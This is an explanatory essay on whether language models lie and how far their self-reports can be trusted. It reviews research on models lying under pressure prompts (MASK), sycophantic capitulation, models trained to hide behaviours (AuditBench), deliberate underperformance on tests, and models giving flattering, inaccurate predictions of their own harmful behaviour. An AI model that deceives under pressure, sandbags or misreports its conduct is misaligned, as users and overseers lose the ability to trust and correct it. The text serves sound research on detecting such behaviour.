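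Four people could say "There is a seahorse emoji" and each do something different. The first remembers seeing it and is honestly mistaken. The second, asked for details, describes the phone it was on without realising that the memory is invented. The third, a phone salesman, says it because it sounds good and has no idea whether it is true. The fourth knows that there is no such emoji and wants a friend to believe there is. Only the fourth is lying by the traditional definition, and a listener cannot tell from the sentence alone which of the four said it.

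### Turning the definition into a test

To apply the definition to a model, researchers can ask it a question when nothing encourages a false answer, ask again when it has a reason to answer falsely, and compare the two answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) reports this comparison for 30 models. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public.

Each example concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. In this example, the model might have to write a press statement for a client who would benefit from a lower number. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, lists six types of pressure prompt. Some ask the model to invent statistics, produce disinformation or continue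 a draft containing falsehoods. Others test whether it will deny a well-known fact, misreport facts supplied in its instructions, or stand by a falsehood it has already stated.

The test then takes three steps:

1. The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, *S*.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, *B*. If not, the model has no belief on the matter.
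3. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. If *S* differs from *B*, the reply counts as a lie. If *B* differs from the truth, *T*, the model is inaccurate.

Honesty and accuracy are therefore separate scores. A model that consistently answers that the seahorse emoji exists, and then states this in a reply, is honest because *S* = *B*, but wrong because *B* ≠ *T*.

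Among ten models the paper lists, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. None of these models gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time, because many replies were evasive. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe current ones. The automatic labels are also imperfect, and agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples.

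Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. Ren and colleagues ranked 27 models by training computing power, accuracy and honesty. The rank correlation with computing power, which can run from −100% to 100%, was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

Part of the second result may come from the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and examples where the model has no consistent belief do not lower it. Larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 60% of examples and a large one in 90%, and each contradicts its belief in half of those examples. The small model then lies in 30% of all examples and the large one in 45%, although both lie equally often when they have a consistent belief.

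### What the test leaves out

Ren and colleagues built an intention to deceive into MASK's examples rather than checking for one. They chose situations in which someone could plausibly use the output to mislead people. In some of these, the model addresses the person it might deceive. In others, it works more like a ghostwriter who drafts a misleading press release for a client who knows the facts. Philosophers could disagree about whether the ghostwriter lies to the public or only helps the client lie.

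*S* and *B* can also differ when nothing in the situation rewards deception. For example, GPT-4 gave false justifications for its wrong answers to hard yes-or-no questions, but rejected most of those justifications in a new conversation. A mechanical comparison of *S* and *B* would label many of them as lies.

### Do consistent answers show what a model believes?

Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs cannot lie by the standard definition. They use "belief" for a fact that a model has stored and uses consistently. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. They cite evidence that models contain structured information of this kind, such as a network trained on the board game Othello that maintains an internal representation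 of the board.

Consistent answers may only show a strong habit. If a model guessed each answer independently at random, all five of its answers to a yes-or-no question would agree about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). The check therefore filters out most random guessing, but a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time would still pass about 59% of the time. A model that had memorised one sentence could also pass the three direct questions without using the fact for anything else. The two indirect questions are better evidence of belief because they require the model to apply the fact in another form.

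The seahorse belief may fail such a check. Several models from 2026 answered that the emoji does not exist, then agreed to "present" it when Opper's request assumed that it did. Their belief about the emoji apparently did not carry over from one kind of request to another, at least in those single runs. One reply is that people's beliefs are patchy too, since someone can know that a shop has closed and still set out for it from habit.

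Another objection is harder to answer. A neutral question removes the reason to lie that the researchers know about, but a model could have one they don't know about. If it gave the same false answer to every neutral question, the researchers would wrongly count the lie as an honest error.

The false "yes" does not count as a lie, whether or not models have beliefs. A model without beliefs cannot lie by the standard definition. If consistent answers do show belief, the models in Vogel's one-word test believed that the emoji exists. Their "yes" could then be a lie only if they had a hidden reason to deceive, and nobody has suggested a plausible reason for them to conceal the contents of Unicode.

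### What hidden states could add

A model that lies consistently might still be detectable from its hidden states. Researchers could look for this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on hidden states from statements they have already labelled. A simple probe calculates

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the hidden state and training sets the numbers in *w* and *b*. The probe does not depend on the model's willingness to answer honestly, which is its main advantage over questions.

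A probe's weakness is its training labels. A probe trained on true and false sentences may learn to detect claims that people often repeat, or the style of reliable text, instead of anything like belief. It would then classify a popular misconception as true. A probe trained on replies in which researchers told the model to lie may detect only the instruction. Accuracy on similar examples can't rule this out, so researchers also need to test the probe on different topics and on lies that arise in other ways.

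Even a fairly accurate probe would raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it detects 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of other statements. If 1% of statements are lies, only about 14% of the flagged statements will be lies.

Changing a hidden state and observing the result gives stronger evidence than reading it. Ren and colleagues tried this on two Llama 2 models. For each training text *x*, they recorded the hidden states for a version with an honest prompt, *x*⁺, and one with a dishonest prompt, *x*⁻. The difference gives a direction:

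*v* = *h*(*x*⁺) − *h*(*x*⁻)

They then trained small additions to the model's weights to move its later hidden states closer to *h*(*x*) + α*v*, where α sets the strength. This raised the honesty score by 6.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The direction therefore affects what the models write, but this doesn't show that it represents a belief or an intention. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Since evasive replies also improve a model's score, both methods may have worked partly by making the models more evasive.

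A useful experiment on the seahorse emoji would compare three statements from the same model: "There is a seahorse emoji", "There is a dolphin emoji", and, after an instruction to mislead the user, "There is no dolphin emoji". If the first is an honest error, a probe that separates lies from honest statements on other topics should give it a reading close to that of the second. If it is a lie, its reading should be closer to that of the third.

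### Classifying the seahorse statements

A model that says "Yes, it exists" about the seahorse emoji is making an honest error, because the models in the one-word test gave the same answer every time. This conclusion would be firmer if researchers also asked indirect questions, such as whether a friend who wants to text a seahorse will find one on an ordinary emoji keyboard. It applies only to models that consistently answer "yes". A newer model that reliably answers "no" but writes "yes" elsewhere needs a separate explanation.

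The model writes "Here it is:" to introduce a seahorse emoji, then outputs a different one, such as a horse. If Huang and Vogel's explanation is right, this is like a typist reaching for one key and pressing another. The model often writes in its next sentence that the emoji is wrong, which would defeat the purpose of a lie.

Some models defend the wrong character instead. Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur and wrote that it belonged to the "fish family". If the model were shown that character in a new conversation, asked what it is, and answered "a dinosaur", its claim about fish would contradict its neutral answer. Even so, the earlier text could have led the model to produce the claim without any intention to deceive, as with GPT-4's false justifications.

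If a model invents a different code point each time it is asked, it has no consistent belief about the number. Its answer is not a lie by the traditional definition, because the model does not believe the number is false. Confabulation is a better description. But the answer could be a lie by Sorensen's broader definition, because the model asserts something it does not believe.

**"I checked the official list."** This is harder to classify. It reports an act, and in a chat without web search or other tools, the act did not happen. Like a claim to have run a program, it may be no more than a likely continuation. A test would begin by asking the model neutrally, several times, whether it can open the Unicode website in this conversation. The classification then depends on the answers:

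| Can it open the website? | Traditional definition | Sorensen's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Honest error | Honest error |
| Answers vary | Confabulation | Lie |
| Always "no" | Lie only if it intends to deceive | Lie |

If the model always answers "no", researchers would still need to test whether it makes the claim to convince the user. They could tell the model that the service logs every website it opens, adding in half of the trials that the user can see the log and in the other half that only an engineer can. If the model makes the claim to persuade the user, it should do so less often when the user could check. If the claim is only a habit of phrasing, it should be about equally common in both halves. Both prompts mention a log, so a difference would be hard to explain by the log reminding the model that no search took place.

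### Is everything a model writes bullshit?

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT neither lies nor hallucinates, because both would require some concern with the truth. They say it is designed to produce convincing text, and that if it has any intentions, its aim is to sound like a person. They conclude that, with or without intentions, it is indifferent to the truth and produces bullshit.

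"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which involves no such intention. The paper concludes that ChatGPT produces at least the soft form. This includes its correct answers, so a model that correctly writes that there is no seahorse emoji would also be bullshitting.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that there is a resemblance but finds the argument too quick. Indifference may be a mental state, in which case a machine without a mind cannot be indifferent. Even if a mere lack of concern is enough, Frankfurt's account is about speakers saying things, which normally requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, because the wind has no intentions.

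Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not require a mind. A model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, a model can bullshit but does not have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it invented a cheerful story. Asked the same question in November, it answered that there was no record of such an incident.

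Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers between the two replies. Two replies are weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same question differently by chance. But researchers could test the definition by looking for a process inside a model that responds to the likely truth of an answer and changes what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues found a partial example in small models. Directions for known and unknown names influenced whether a model declined to answer, though they tracked familiarity rather than truth.

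Training also ties models more closely to the truth than the argument from design suggests. Developers score many answers as right or wrong, which favours models that answer correctly, though it also rewards guessing. A defender of Hicks and colleagues could reply that a human bullshitter who benefits from being right is still a bullshitter.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher's and other earlier replies do not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. Routledge objects that their account has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge also presents evidence that calling models bullshit machines is counterproductive in education.

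The label "bullshit" fits some statements about the seahorse emoji better than others. When a model picks a code point from many almost equally likely numbers, it comes close to answering without regard for truth. But its consistent "yes" when asked whether the emoji exists could have come from relevant evidence, such as the many other sea animals in Unicode. Calling every statement bullshit would obscure this difference.

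### Deception in other situations

An honest error about an emoji is no evidence that a model never deceives. In the 2025 MASK results, GPT-4o made statements that contradicted what it otherwise held to be true. After each reply to a prompt that pressured it to lie, Ren and colleagues asked the model whether it had lied. They worded this question to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role. Excluding evasive replies, the model's answer matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases.

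The admission is not strong evidence of introspection, because GPT-4o could have reread its statement, compared it with what it had learned about the subject, and concluded that the statement was false. The admission also does not prove that the model intended to deceive when it wrote the statement. But the model usually had the conflicting information available immediately afterwards, and the false statement served the goal in the prompt. Neither an honest error nor missing knowledge explains both facts together.

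Ren and colleagues also asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes lied less often on MASK. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model may lie when it values honesty less than its other goals. But they compared different models, so differences in post-training could have produced both the preferences and the honesty.

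A model's statements can contradict its internal processing without being deceptive. Claude's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 can be explained without assuming that it intended to deceive. The models in Young's tests often left the planted hint out of their final answers, but leaving something out does not meet the traditional definition of lying.

Researchers could test for deception with the seahorse emoji itself, using a model that now consistently answers that the emoji does not exist. They could ask the model to reply to a customer of an emoji app whose owner wants people to believe the app's seahorse is an official Unicode character. If the model wrote "Yes, Unicode has a seahorse emoji", MASK would count the sentence as a lie.

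## How much should a model's description of itself be trusted?

A model's self-report can mislead a user through an honest error as well as a lie, so where the model could have got the information is a better guide to how far to trust the report than whether the model is honest. The table sorts self-reports by these possible sources. Its trust levels are rough judgments from the evidence in this section and earlier ones, for use before anyone has tested the model in question.

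| Self-report | What the model could know it from | Usual error | Outside check | Starting trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I searched the web" | Its prompt or tool log | Reports an action that never took place | Read the prompt or log | High if it can quote the record, otherwise low |
| "I am a transformer" | Training text about its model family | Describes an older or different model | Read the developer's documentation | Medium |
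| "I would refuse" or "I can do this" | Text about AI assistants, or a trial run | Too favourable and too general | Run the task many times | Low |
| "I chose B because of the data" | Its written reasoning, or theories about how people decide | Gives a plausible reason and omits the real one | Remove the supposed reason and repeat the question | Low, but higher for reasoning written before the answer |
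| "I notice an unusual thought" | Possibly its hidden states | Describes its own text or invents details | Change the state but keep the text the same | Very low |

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on the reasons models give for their answers. The models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts, a lower share than Young found.

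A model can seem to report its internal state when it may only be guessing from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. Singh and colleagues also found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as models at predicting labels that researchers had derived from the models' hidden states.

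### Predictions of its own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether models can predict how they will behave. It uses nine models, three of which were tested both with and without reasoning, and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user. Each evaluation covers many situations. For example, one measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in each school subject.

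The researchers measured these rates, asked the models to predict them, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they do not track it at all.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
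| Its answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. When given only a description, models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for a generic agent.

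This does not contradict *Looking Inward*, which tested predictions about single responses that a model might simulate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is different because no single run of the model contains it. They also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict narrow parts of that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before the training.

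The study can't rule out that some models recognised the tests and behaved unusually well. Its comparison of large and small models is also too imprecise to exclude a small improvement with size.

Models do have some useful information about which tasks they can complete. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking a model to look for bugs in the work gave the most realistic estimates.

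Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on one set of computer tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. A model's estimates may therefore help a user judge which of two tasks is riskier, but the percentages themselves are not reliable.

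### How much "I can do this" should change your mind

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the model makes it more often when it is true than when it is false. As an illustration, suppose a model says "I can do this" in 95% of cases where it can do the task and in 80% of cases where it can't. Someone who starts with even odds should update them as follows:

odds after the statement = 1 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19

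Odds of 1.19 to 1 equal a probability of about 54%. The statement raises the probability only slightly from the original 50%, even though the model almost always produces the statement when it is true.

A refusal would be more informative. This model outputs "I can't" in 5% of the cases where it can do the task and 20% of the cases where it can't. Starting from even odds, a refusal changes the odds that it can do the task to 0.05/0.20, or 1 to 4, so the probability falls from 50% to 20%.

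The 80% figure matters most, but users rarely know it because they seldom ask about tasks they already know the model can't do. For emoji, they can estimate it by asking whether the model can print each of ten that exist and ten that don't. If the model says yes to all twenty, its answers give no information about which ones it can print.

### Checking an emoji

Three steps test a claim about an emoji without relying on the model's own account:

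1. **Ask for the character.** In a new chat, ask the model to print only the seahorse emoji. Ask for a dolphin too, to confirm that the service displays emoji correctly.
2. **Read the code point.** Copy the result into a tool that displays code points. In the programming language Python, `hex(ord(c))` returns the code point of a single character *c*. For the horse face, the result is `0x1f434`, which means U+1F434. Some emoji, such as the merman, combine several code points, so the tool should list all of them.
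3. **Look it up.** Find the code point in Unicode's current emoji list and compare its official name with what the model called it. Then search the list for "seahorse".

The second step is useful because an older phone may display the new cracking face as an empty box even when the model has printed it. The code point would confirm that the output was correct.

The third step determines whether the emoji exists. The Unicode Consortium's *Emoji Submission* page explains that emoji effectively cannot exist in text until the consortium standardises them. It also mentions stickers, emoji-style images that some apps offer. A seahorse sticker can appear beside real emoji on a phone, but it is a picture with no code point.

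### Why "Are you sure?" is weak evidence

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may respond to the hint of doubt whether its answer was right or wrong, even though the question adds no information about Unicode. In one conversation that a user posted online, Claude 4 printed two wrong animal emoji and then correctly concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it said that there was one and printed a wave emoji.

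Expressing doubt about a model's answer can do more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models responded to pushback by changing about 42% and 43% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. If the first model had answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would lose about 29 correct answers after pushback and gain about 4, leaving at most 45.

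Models also differ in how they respond to being challenged, and a changed answer could be a correction or a concession. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some abandoned correct answers, while others strongly resisted the challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven leading models, comparing each challenged conversation with the same conversation without the challenge. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written work.

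A model repeating its answer is not much better evidence that the answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied 81 factual errors that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Letting the model abstain did not reliably separate errors from correct answers either, because it abstained on 94% of the questions behind these errors but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice.

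Giving the model a source worked better. When Tran added a retrieved sentence containing the correct answer, models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors. When the sentence lacked the answer, they corrected at most 16% and abandoned up to 70% of their correct answers. The models also often adopted a plausible wrong answer supplied by the user, so a model that agrees with a source may not have checked it. The experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. To find out whether a seahorse emoji exists, it is safer to read the Unicode list than to ask the model to reconsider.

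### Why several models can agree on the same mistake

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have never met, because the models have often learned from much of the same text and can share its errors and gaps. In Vogel's one-word test, models from three companies all wrongly answered that the seahorse emoji exists.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting can't show which model that is.

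*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their average correlation was about 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size and correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as this number of independent forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With three forecasts and ρ = 0.77, the result is about 1.2. For three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 2.1.

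Choosing better models does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. These correlations do not prove that shared training text is the cause, since models can also share developers or starting weights. Disagreement is still useful, because if one model answers that the emoji exists and another that it doesn't, one of them is wrong and the user has a reason to look it up.

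### Can training make self-reports accurate?

Training could improve self-reports by giving a model access to its own state or by teaching it to guess that state better. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the state but not the text, as in concept injection, and checking whether the report changes to match.

#### Confessions

In 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for honesty in the confession did not depend on how well the model had performed the task. Scoring the two separately removes the penalty that a model might face under a single combined score for admitting that it took a forbidden shortcut.

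The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. This low false-negative rate is informative only alongside the rate of false confessions, because a model that confessed after every answer would have a false-negative rate of zero.

A model writes its confession after its answer, so it can reread the answer and judge it as an outside reader would. Training models to confess may therefore teach them to admit what they can already detect, without giving them new access to their internal states. This training would not correct an honest error such as the false "yes" about the seahorse emoji.

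Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for its main answers, which could in theory make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is off while the model writes its main answer.

#### Explaining their own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses experiments on the models to determine which explanations are correct. In one task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded the model's answer with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

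After being trained to explain itself, Qwen3-8B was exactly right in 83.4% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, was right in 58.1%, and Qwen without this training was right in 8.9%. In a second task, the models predicted what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's hidden states. The trained Qwen scored 64.0%, Llama 54.1% and the untrained Qwen 5.0%.

Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that it used information about itself. But in the hint task, it could have simulated its answer without the hint. A third task, describing what activates an internal feature, shows that the explainer does not have to be the model being explained. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, probably because the two have similar hidden states. The paper warns that in high-stakes uses, researchers must always check such explanations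 with more rigorous methods.

#### Reporting learned behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known quirks, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own quirk, and applied it to models with behaviours it had not been trained on.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 59% of cases with the adapter and in 53% with the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

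Its main weakness is that it often falsely reported a quirk from its training examples when applied to a model with none of the trained quirks. It was also worse at finding behaviours already present in the original model. For two of these, correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% of replies to 8% and 10%.

These descriptions are better evidence of access than a confession, because they often matched behaviours that the conversation did not reveal. Adding just one fixed direction to the hidden states also made models describe their quirks more often, which suggests that the models already had the information. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

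#### Training on changed states

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether models have access to their own internal values. The researchers trained small models to report simple values, such as the activation of one neuron at a particular word. After ordinary training, the models reported these values accurately on new text. But when the researchers replaced a value while the model was running, its reports about later layers usually didn't change to match. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information, as someone might guess the temperature from the date without reading a thermometer.

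Tang and colleagues then replaced the value during training too, and rewarded the model for reporting the new one. The quantity that training minimises was

*L* = *w* *L*_natural + (1 − *w*) *L*_changed + β *L*_drift

The first two terms measure errors in reporting natural and replaced values, and *w* sets the balance between them. The last term limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. This largely fixed the problem and also improved reports of natural values, especially on unfamiliar text such as Bengali.

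This training did teach the models to access their internal states, but only very specific ones. They could report values at new positions in a text, but not from neurons or layers absent from their training. The main experiments used models with only 1 and 2 billion parameters, and for neurons the researchers read the report from an added numerical output, not from words. These results don't show that a model could learn to report a missing link between "seahorse" and a character, but researchers could test this with a similar method. They could suppress the link to the dolphin emoji in half of the training examples and reward the model for correctly reporting whether the link works.

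### The cost of too much doubt and too much trust

A safety reviewer who ignored all self-reports would lose information. The AuditBench models had learned to hide their behaviours, yet the adapter often revealed them. Shenoy and colleagues also applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' replies reported such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for similar models that do not deliberately underperform.

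By the earlier formula, one such report raises the probability that a model is deliberately underperforming from 50% to about 68%. If only 5% of models underperformed deliberately, the report would raise the probability to about 10%, which would be too low to reject a model but high enough to justify more tests.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's answer of "I would not" should not reassure anyone, because models understate their harmful behaviour. A reviewer who skipped a test because of such an answer could miss the behaviour the test was meant to find. When a direct test is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking what AI agents in general would do.

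The same problem arises in debates about whether AI systems have experiences, but there is no comparable outside check. A model can learn in training to claim feelings or to deny them. If it would write "I feel curious" in 90% of conversations on the subject whether or not it had experiences, the statement would not change the odds that it has them. A denial would be equally uninformative if the model had learned to write it either way.

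Dismissing every such report is also risky, because if some AI system did have experiences, its reports might be one of the few signs of them. Researchers could give more weight to reports that change with an internal state while the input text stays the same. This would be evidence that the model can report the state, but not that the state feels like anything.
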